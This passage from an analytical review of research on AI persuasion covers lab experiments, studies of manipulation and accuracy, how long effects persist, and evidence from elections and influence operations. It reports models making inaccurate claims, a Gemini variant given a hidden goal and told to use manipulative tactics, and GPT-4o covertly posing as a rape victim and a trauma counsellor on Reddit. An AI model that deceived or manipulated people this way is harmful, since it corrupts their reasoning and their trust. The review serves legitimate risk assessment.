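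Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to rely on information and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Across the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had a strong one. These associations may be misleading, because a model might suggest action only once the listener is already being persuaded. If all the chatbots supplied plenty of facts, the differences between them may also have been too small to show an effect. Still, the fall in GPT-5's effect came from a randomised comparison, and a simple rule that more information means more persuasion cannot explain it.

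If the number of claims does account for most of AI's lead, there may be a limit to how much more persuasive it can get in a single conversation. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so each tripling of the number of claims added a similar amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of about four points. Gaining another four by adding claims would take more than 100, and few people could read that many in a quarter of an hour. A more persuasive AI would have to find better arguments or have more conversations with the same person.

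The format also put humans at a disadvantage they might not face elsewhere. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker can normally paste in a prepared paragraph. Speech would remove much of AI's speed advantage, because a listener can follow only a limited number of words a minute. OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4o's spoken conversations had about two-thirds of the effect of human ones, but that was a much older model.

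### Why it matters that people miss false claims

In the study of 707 issues, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combinations of settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

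Falsehoods did not seem to make these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors more likely occur because a model that has to keep producing factual claims runs short of accurate ones. If so, a company could probably make its models more truthful without making them much less persuasive, and a rule against deliberate lying would miss most of the errors.

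Participants could barely tell how accurate the AI was. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

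Human persuaders usually have some reason to be careful, because a listener who catches them in a falsehood may stop trusting everything else they say. When listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, that reason disappears, and accuracy depends mainly on the companies that train the AI models and the people who write their instructions. Evaluators also have to check a model's claims to find out whether it manipulated people, because they can't learn this by asking those people afterwards.

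Errors may be spread unevenly too. In the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the truth. Checking every claim would not catch every misleading argument, because arguments made up of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

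These findings don't prove that AI persuasion leaves people worse informed, because that depends on which model they talk to and what they would otherwise have read or heard. Some of the models in the June 2026 study were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Political leaflets and speeches are often misleading too.

### Whether manipulation works better than argument

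Most of these experiments don't distinguish good arguments from manipulative tactics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. As in the company's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, they separated efficacy, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, from propensity, how often the model uses manipulative tactics. The eight tactics included appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency.

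Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked with a version that had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive. The third group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could make a commitment, such as signing a petition or staking bonus money on their chosen investment strategy. They learned only at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

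In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when the model had only a hidden goal. But the more manipulative version was usually no more effective. On policy, both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, both versions led more people than the cards did to change their minds and stake money, though the more manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held.

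Manipulation made the clearest difference on health, where the version instructed to manipulate changed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Gemini's built-in caution on medical subjects may have made it dull, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they were written as reviews by other users.

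Among individual tactics, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while maligning opponents and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since a model may appeal to fear when a listener is already resisting.

On this evidence, counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to estimate how much influence a model has. Training a model to stop using them would still be worthwhile, because manipulation harms people's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. But the model might remain almost as persuasive, so a company worried about the outcome would have to measure persuasiveness separately. It would also have to test in more than one country, because participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and most persuasion research uses British or American volunteers.

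The study shows that a conversation with Gemini usually influences people more than a set of cards does, which is a much lower standard than the one Hackenburg and colleagues set. It did not compare Gemini with human manipulators.

### What the designs leave out

Everyone in these experiments agreed to take part, mostly for money. People who would never join a survey may also ignore or distrust a political chatbot. In the June 2026 study, AI's lead held up in nearly all the subgroups the researchers examined, but everyone in those subgroups had volunteered to talk.

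Participants also heard from only one side, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from rival parties, newspapers and relatives. In the election experiments, chatbots for each candidate won over some of the other's supporters, so two campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. Researchers would learn more about elections by having participants talk with one chatbot from each side, or go home and discuss the matter with their family, than by running another contest between AI and debaters.

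A single conversation of about 14 minutes cannot test some of the more serious worries, such as whether influence builds up over hundreds of conversations or how much people would yield to an assistant they had trusted for years. Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the participants again after five to ten months.

Experiments can also underestimate what AI could do, because ethical researchers won't use some of the tactics a determined manipulator would. Linch points to an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum OpenAI had used for its tests. The model posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users. In OpenAI's own test, contractors had rated the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The methods differ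 too much for a precise comparison, and users of that forum have invited others to change their minds. But inventing personal experience may give AI an advantage that approved studies cannot measure.

Google DeepMind is also looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). So far, the strongest results concern policies that participants had little personal stake in and sums of money they could easily do without.

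### How the results compare with OpenAI's old levels

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model as persuasive as a randomly chosen person was a Medium risk. Leading models are now well above that level, beating random laypeople by 8.2 points. Cost was also central to OpenAI's definition, and the models are probably far cheaper than human persuaders, since the researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour.

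Whether today's models would reach High depends on which standard OpenAI applied. If beating the best humans in text was enough, as the o3-mini rating suggested, several current models would probably qualify, and the old rules would have delayed their release until safeguards lowered the rating. The written definition described a "country-wide change agent", and no one has tested whether a model could be one.

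The results are much further from Critical, the level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Even when people were willing to listen and no one argued the other side, AI failed to persuade 52% of those who initially opposed a proposal, although they had nothing to lose by agreeing. When real money was involved, AI increased donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence per person.

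## Follow-up studies of how long the effects last

Most of the opinion change measured right after an AI conversation disappears within months. Three studies of political persuasion followed up with their participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* did so after one month, the American election experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) after a little longer, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* after five to ten months.

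| Study and persuader | Delay | Effect right after (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, GPT-4o, first conversation | One month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| The same, second conversation | One month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| The same, written message | One month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues, chatbot | Over a month | 2–3 | Too small to detect directly | 25–34% |
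| *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

### After one month

The written message kept more of its effect than the conversations did. Right after the experiment, talking with GPT-4o was almost three points more persuasive than reading 200 words by the same model. A month later the gap was about 0.2 points. The estimate for the written message is imprecise, so conversation may have kept some of its lead, but the gap shrank too much for chance to explain. A campaign that reaches voters a month before polling day might do about as well with a leaflet as with AI conversations, and it is much easier to get people to read a leaflet than to talk with a chatbot.

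Lin and colleagues recorded each person's preference between Trump and Harris before the conversation, immediately after it and at the follow-up. Each point of immediate change predicted 0.34 of a point of change remaining at the follow-up, compared with the full point expected if nothing had faded. This is the source of the common summary that "a third" of the effect lasts.

Lin and colleagues chose this method because a small effect that has mostly faded is hard to detect. In their simulations, it detected a lasting effect 85% of the time, versus 41% for a plain comparison of the groups at follow-up. However, it tracks every change in a person's answers during the session, including changes the chatbot did not cause. They acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that little else could have shifted people's views in the roughly eight minutes between the first two measurements.

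The plain comparison gave a similar figure, 26% of the original effect, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for voting intentions were less consistent. Immediately after the conversations, the choice of chatbot changed the share who would vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points and the share who would vote for Trump by 2.2. At follow-up, the difference was 3.0 points for Harris but had disappeared for Trump. There is no obvious reason for only one of these effects to last, so the study was probably too small to measure either well.

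In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) treat the third of the effect that remained as an answer to critics who had dismissed the initial shifts as volatile and inconsequential. That is fair, but a campaign would still lose most of its gains within a month, even if its opponents did nothing to reverse them.

### Effects that faded less

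Some other studies found little or no fading, mostly over a week or two. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), GPT-3.5 argued for controversial policies such as legal kidney markets, and most of the attitude changes remained a week later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) studied 400 people and found that an AI dialogue made participants more willing than a control group to accept that they might be wrong. The average gain was the same after 14 days, but the margin of error is wide enough that about half of it could have been lost.

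The study closest to the worry about value drift is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as promoting an underperforming relative, using a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency where a participant had been strict, and for strictness where they had been lenient. As a control, a different chatbot held neutral conversations about other acts. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 straight after it and 6.8 when they returned.

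Teng and colleagues say the effect lasted and even strengthened. It plausibly lasted, but there is little sign that it strengthened, because ratings in the control condition fell by the same 0.17 points between the second and third measurements. The design also has a weakness, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way when people answer the same question twice. The control acts started nearer the middle, so they are an imperfect check on this drift. The researchers report that further analyses ruled the problem out, but the study had so few participants that the finding needs repeating.

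*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. The effects of debunking may last unusually long, because someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false has a definite fact to remember, and most of the people around them probably agree with their new view. Neither is necessarily true of someone a chatbot has persuaded to support a change in housing policy.

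### After five to ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments to answer the same questions again. For the three experiments on policy opinions, 2,782 people did so, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, which is small but distinguishable from zero (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers put retention at 14%, though the rounded figures give closer to 15%. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

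AI therefore kept a lead over people, but it had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The human effect could have been as high as 1.9 points, or about a quarter of its original size, so the two retention rates may not differ, and the result does not show that AI's persuasion fades more slowly. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that it fades faster. This counts against a reasonable expectation, since AI's long, rapid messages gave people less time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions formed with less thought tend to fade sooner.

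They also gave participants from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and let them donate part of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to an estimated 1.4 pence, and was probably no more than 5, so at least two-thirds of it had gone.

These results bear on OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be instantaneous or irremediable. If Mowshowitz is right that the company regards persuasion as reversible, the results support that view for single conversations, since people mostly returned to their earlier opinions without any intervention. However, this does not undo whatever they did in the meantime.

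### People who do not return

Attrition, the loss of participants between one survey and the next, can bias these figures in either direction. For example, if people who felt that a chatbot had misled them skipped the second survey, the effects would seem to last longer than they did.

One precaution is to assume that every participant who missed the follow-up went back to their original opinion. In the American election experiment, 16% of participants did not return, and Lin and colleagues found that this worst-case assumption lowered retention from 34% to 25%. About 31% of the participants in Hackenburg's policy experiments were missing from the re-survey, and the same assumption would cut retention there from 14% to roughly 10%.

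Hackenburg and colleagues focused on whether dropout could explain AI's lead over people. Participants who had talked with AI and those who had talked with a human returned at similar rates. The lead also remained when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who had tended to drop out, and when they calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted it. However, they had not registered their follow-up plan in advance, so they had more freedom to choose how to analyse the results than in the original experiments.

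### Why lasting effects count against politeness

Participants who have spent 15 minutes hearing the case for a policy can guess what result the researchers hope for. Some may raise their rating to be helpful, without having changed their minds. A control conversation about a non-political topic does not remove this problem, because it gives people no hint about which way to change their rating.

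Politeness is a poor explanation for a difference that lasts for months, because participants would have to remember which side their partner had taken and still want to please the researchers ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue against inattention as an explanation, because inattentive answers would not keep leaning in the same direction.

But the follow-up confirms only that the part of the effect that lasted was real. Some of the 11 points that vanished may have been politeness rather than persuasion. If, say, three of the original 12.9 points were politeness, the real effect was 9.9 points, and people kept 19% of it. Real persuasion would then be somewhat weaker, but also somewhat more durable, than the headline results suggest.

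### How repeated influence could add up

A single conversation that loses 86% of its effect would do little to change a society's values. An assistant that people use every week could do more, because each conversation can influence them before the effect of earlier ones has faded. The following calculation illustrates how this might work, though it assumes a one-point push that nobody has measured.

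Suppose that each month's use of an assistant moves a person's opinion by *e* points, and that a share *r* of any accumulated shift survives to the next month. The total shift is then:

after one month: e

after two months: e + re

after three months: e + re + r²e

in the long run: e ÷ (1 − r)

The total stops growing once a month's fading cancels out a month's push. If opinions faded at a steady rate, *r* is about 0.82, because 0.82 to the tenth power is about 0.14, the share that remained after ten months. With a push of one point a month, the total would therefore level off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 5.6 points, and would get most of the way there within a year.

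The one-month studies lead to a very different estimate. If only 36% of the effect survives each month, the total effect of repeating the same push levels off at 1.6 points, so repetition adds little to what a single month would do. But at that rate, less than 0.01% of the effect would remain after ten months, and the re-survey found 14%. The studies used different models and issues, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly afterwards.

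The simple formula doesn't fit that pattern, but one can still add up what remains of each month's push. If 36% of a push is left after one month and 14% after ten, and it fades at a steady rate after the first month, the total levels off at about 4.6 points.

| Assumption about fading | Where a one-point monthly push settles |
|---|---|
| Steady, with 25% surviving each month | 1.3 points |
| Steady, with 36% surviving each month | 1.6 points |
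| Steady, with 42% surviving each month | 1.7 points |
| Steady, with 14% left after ten months | 5.6 points |
| Fast then slow: 36% left after one month, 14% after ten | 4.6 points |
| The same, but the last 14% never fades | Never settles; about 19 points after ten years |

The main uncertainty is whether a small part of each push is permanent. If it is, as in the last row, the total keeps growing for as long as the pushes continue. So how much influence could accumulate depends heavily on what happens after ten months, and no study of AI persuasion seems to have followed people that long. The 14% retention figure is also uncertain, because the margin of error around the 1.9 points allows retention from about 3% to 26%. On the steady assumption, the total would then settle between 3.4 and 7.8.

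All these figures assume that every attempt at persuasion pushes in the same direction and that the tenth works as well as the first. The second assumption cannot hold when the effects are large. By the same formula, a monthly conversation as persuasive as those in Hackenburg's experiments would move someone by 72 points, which is further than most people can move on a 100-point scale. People who already agree have less room to move, and they have already heard the arguments.

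The calculation also leaves out changes in opposing influence over time. Some of the effect in these studies may have faded because participants returned to friends, newspapers and politicians that had not been influenced by the chatbot. If everyone in a town used an assistant with the same slant, the people around them would no longer counter its influence, and *r* could be higher than any experiment on scattered individuals suggests.

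### The missing experiment

The formula assumes that a new conversation adds to what remains of the last one's effect, which nobody seems to have tested. A new conversation might instead only return someone who has drifted back towards their old opinion to where the first conversation left them. In that case, the assistant could maintain the first change in a person's opinion but not increase it, however often they talked.

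Testing whether influence accumulates would take an experiment that repeats the persuasion over months. Researchers could randomly assign people to weekly conversations with an assistant that leans one way on an issue, a single such conversation, or weekly conversations with a neutral assistant, and measure everyone's opinion each month. If influence accumulates, the gap between the first and third groups should keep widening for some time. If each conversation only renews the effect of the last, the gap should stay near the level a single conversation produces. Another survey a year after the conversations ended would help show whether any of the change was permanent. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects, but no published study appears to have run such a test over months.

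The study that comes closest to testing whether AI's influence accumulates is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which had Italian adults discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. Its 3,080 conversations are useful for studying how people respond to AI over time, but they cannot show whether influence accumulates. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in participants' arguments rather than argue for a fixed position, so the models did not push everyone in the same direction. Every participant talked with a model, so there was no control group. Participants also estimated for themselves how much their views had changed after each session, which is less reliable than comparing their opinions before and after.

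Carrillo and colleagues also lost most of the people who registered. Of 2,644, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 passed the quality checks. People willing to debate a chatbot about maths anxiety every week for four weeks may not be typical.

Longer programmes are feasible, however. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned most of their 1,400 American participants, all adults, to 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI. The rest had no AI sessions and served as a comparison group, which *Talk2AI* lacks. The study was about personal advice and people's social lives, but the same design could measure political or moral opinions.

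Later conversations may affect people differently from the first. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. That might make each conversation more persuasive than the last, and a formula with a constant *e* would then underestimate the total effect. Familiarity might instead make people quicker to spot the chatbot's habits and discount them. Hackenburg's re-survey had a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, so a repeated-exposure study of similar size could probably distinguish a shift that settles at 1.6 points from one that settles at 5.6.

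## Evidence from elections and influence operations

Campaigns and propagandists have had access to persuasive chatbots for several years. If the laboratory effects fully carried over to ordinary life, elections should show some trace of them by now. So far nobody has shown that AI persuasion decided an election, or that a covert operation using AI changed public opinion in a country. The largest test to date is the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns used AI to make advertisements and text voters.

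### AI-generated advertisements

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). This implies that they spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total by early September at just under $80 million, spread over 164 ads, so more than half of the money came in the last two months.

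The project, a university group that tracks political advertising, says its count is too low. It looks for ads that news reports describe as AI-generated, that carry an AI label, or that have visibly artificial images. But Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no label. The count would also miss an ad written by a chatbot but performed by people.

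Republicans then lost badly. Their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). James Talarico, a Democrat, was among the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, realistic videos of people doing or saying things they never did, and he won the Senate race in Texas.

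Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, the side that sent most of them should have done better than its polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

This makes a large effect from the ads unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one. Polls are wrong for many reasons, such as bad guesses about who will turn out, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a half-point gain in the other. Also, anyone an ad persuaded in July would have told pollsters their new preference in October, so the ad's effect would not have appeared as a gap between the polls and the result.

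AI-generated ads also made up less than 3% of spending on political advertising, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). If each dollar spent on them achieved as much as two dollars spent on ordinary ads, that would be like increasing all political advertising by less than 3%, and nobody could detect such a change in the election results.

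The Texas Senate race shows how little one can infer from a single election. Only a third of the $89 million spent on ads for the race in two weeks of late October favoured the Democrats. The Republicans lost despite having twice as much advertising overall, so their defeat is weak evidence about the AI ads in particular.

The midterm ads tested cheap video production, not the conversational persuasion measured in experiments. In those experiments, AI models answered each person's objections and fitted dozens of factual claims into a conversation. A thirty-second video does neither, and a deepfake of an opponent may fail for the same reasons as an ordinary attack ad.

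### Chatbots that text voters

Text-message canvassing is much closer to the experiments. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor promises an answer within 30 seconds, in any language. The campaign gives the system approved material and instructions. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about, and in some cases try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, decided to use one even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

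Few voters reply. One campaign reported a response from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli. For every 100,000 people texted, that gives:

replies = 100,000 × 1.7% = 1,700

long exchanges = 1,700 × 10% to 1,700 × 20% = 170 to 340

So at most about one voter in 300 had a conversation as long as those in the experiments. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the choice of chatbot changed the share of people who would vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points. If the long text exchanges had the same effect, they would produce between 5 and 11 votes. If all 1,700 replies led to conversations with that effect, the campaign would gain about 53 votes. These estimates are high because the 3.1 points compare two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, and a single campaign's chatbot would have less effect.

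Other reports suggest even lower reply rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Both statements can be true if many voters got several texts before they answered. The firm considers a conversation long after ten texts, which may take only a few minutes.

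The best-documented case comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026. To support the liberal judge Chris Taylor, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

| Who did the texting | Number contacted | Replies or conversations | Per 100,000 |
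|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign that Tadepalli cites | Not stated | 1.7% of voters | 1,700 |
| Vector Political's clients | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 800–1,200 |
| Defend Our Courts | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 | About 900 |

Some of these replies may have been requests to stop. If we assume the same 3.1-point effect as before, 10,000 real conversations would have won Taylor roughly 300 votes. That could have mattered in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes decided the presidency, but Taylor won by a wide margin.

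That victory doesn't show that the chatbot worked, just as the Republicans' losses don't show that AI ads failed. To measure the chatbot's effect, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters off its texting list, then survey both them and the voters it texted. No campaign appears to have published such a comparison from the midterms. Santalucia told NPR that clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they are unsure how voters would react. Any unpublished results could include successes as well as failures.

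A low reply rate also matters less when each text costs very little. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of persuading voters through chatbots and through ordinary campaigning. They used two survey experiments and a simulation of real campaign conditions, and accounted for both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. They estimated a cost per persuaded voter of $48–75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, figures that Simon quotes.

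Saving a quarter to a half of its costs would help a campaign, but this is far from the nearly free mass persuasion that OpenAI had in mind in its 2023 framework. The cost per vote would probably also rise as a campaign expanded, because the people most willing to talk with a chatbot would be among the first to answer.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the gap between laboratory and election results to the scarcity of attention. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and thinks the volunteers probably don't hold their opinions very strongly and treat the AI as trustworthy by default. A canvasser has none of these advantages. Simon adds that changing a view someone has already formed is even harder.

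They get some support from research that predates chatbots. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. It did find effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but those effects faded.

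This finding fits the attention argument less well than it first seems to. Some of the canvassing experiments compared only voters who had answered the door, and these voters still did not change their vote after giving the canvasser at least some attention. Party loyalty is probably a large part of the reason, since most voters in a general election know which party they prefer. A better persuader might overcome some of that resistance, but could not persuade people who never open a text.

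Kalla and Broockman's result also applies mainly to contests between two parties. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give voters less guidance. An AI model that is better than human canvassers would therefore have more opportunity to change votes in a local referendum than in a presidential race, and its influence would be least likely to show up in a national total.

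Cheap chatbots may also make voters' attention harder to get. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. A voter in Cleveland complained of getting up to five political texts a day. If every campaign can afford a chatbot, voters will get more messages and probably ignore a larger share of them. The attention argument could therefore get stronger as AI improves, at least for messages that people did not ask for.

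### Covert influence operations

Foreign propagandists face the same shortage of attention, and they also have to hide who they are. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT. It grades the operations on the Breakout Scale, which the influence operations investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale measures how far an operation's content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

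| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social networks repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
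| 6 | It leads to a change in policy or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from May 2024, scored above 2. Tadepalli calls such operations "*hilariously* ineffective" and points out that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The models could produce any number of fluent comments, but these weren't enough to attract an audience.

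OpenAI's later reports include at least a partial exception. In February 2025 the company described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States, which news sites in Latin America published. The operation seems to have paid for some of these placements, which probably brought the articles attention that the writing alone would not have attracted.

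The scale has two limits as a measure of persuasion. It measures how far a post spreads rather than whether people believe it, so a post that millions see and dismiss can score higher than one that convinces a thousand. It also depends on public evidence. If an AI posing as a colleague privately messaged an official for a month and persuaded them to leak a document, an observer would have nothing to grade. The threat models that concern the European Union are closer to this kind of operation than to a network of fake accounts.

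OpenAI's record is also a biased sample. The company presumably catches careless operators more often than careful ones, and an operation that ran an open model on its own computers would never appear in its data. The failed operations it reports therefore show that AI does not make clumsy propaganda effective, but they can't show how often skilled propagandists succeed.

In a more recent case, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of sockpuppets (fake accounts with invented owners) arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Their arguments probably didn't, but changing minds may not have been the purpose. Hundreds of accounts can make an opinion look more common than it is, which might mislead a politician who counts replies without reading any of them closely.

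### The Reddit experiment

One covert use of AI does appear to have persuaded people. Over several months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum ChangeMyView without its users' consent.

The researchers compared three versions of the AI. The first received only the post. The second also received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from the poster's earlier posts. The researchers trained the third on comments that had previously succeeded on the forum. They counted a comment as successful if it earned a "delta", which members award to comments that change their view.

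According to the researchers' draft, human comments earned a delta about 3% of the time, compared with 18% for the personalised AI, 17% for the generic version and 9% for the specially trained version. The tiny gain from personalisation matches the finding of the much larger British study of 707 issues. The poor result for extra training conflicts with that study, but copying the style of earlier winning comments is a cruder method than predicting which reply will persuade a particular listener.

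The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, so the moderators informed the members in April 2025 and complained to the university. The experiment caused a public outcry, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Other researchers therefore have only a short summary and cannot check the analysis.

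Linch considers the experiment more realistic than most because it was unethical, as real manipulation would be. That is a fair point about tactics, but the setting was unusually favourable to the AI because people had asked for counterarguments, so it did not have to win their attention. A delta is also easy to give, and nobody checked months later whether those who gave one still held their new view. The human rate of 3% covers everyone who commented, including people who put in little effort.

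The experiment supports the attention argument in one way, because AI persuaded people in a place where it already had an audience. It also suggests that detection is unreliable, which makes the absence of known successes weaker evidence that there have been none. Reddit's filters reportedly blocked some of the accounts early on, but the others kept posting for months in a closely moderated forum full of people who enjoy picking arguments apart. The moderators found out because the researchers told them, which a propagandist would not have done.

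### When voters ask the chatbot

Campaigns have to interrupt people to reach them, whereas people choose to bring their questions to an assistant such as ChatGPT. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). This implies that about a fifth of adults get information this way. Fewer use chatbots to learn about elections. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10–15% of Americans did so.

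Americans ask chatbots about 650,000 political questions a week, according to an estimate in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. That is more than twenty times the number of conversations Vector Political's systems had held in about half a year. A question is less than a conversation, but the gap is still large, and chatbot companies did not have to text anyone to get these questions.

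The estimate of 650,000 questions a week is hard to reconcile with the surveys. A tenth of American adults is roughly 27 million people, so each would ask an average of one question every ten months or so. Either most of these people consult a chatbot about politics only once or twice before an election, or the estimate is much too low. If they do consult chatbots that rarely, most voters' exposure is slight, and a shift in the answers would have to be strong to matter.

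The answers vary in quality. McQue reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong. A wrong polling date can lose a candidate a vote without changing anyone's opinion. McQue also found chatbots recommending candidates, whereas the study that NOTUS describes found that they would not endorse anyone. Whether a chatbot recommends a candidate probably depends on how people ask. A model might refuse to endorse anyone but still explain which candidate better fits the priorities a voter lists.

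Campaigns have already begun to adapt. The same study compared chatbots' answers about two candidates for the Senate in Georgia, Democrat Jon Ossoff and Republican Mike Collins. The chatbots repeatedly drew on Ossoff's website because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Republicans had the advantage on the economy because the party had presented one consistent message across its websites, official records and news coverage, which the models repeated more coherently than the Democrats' scattered arguments.

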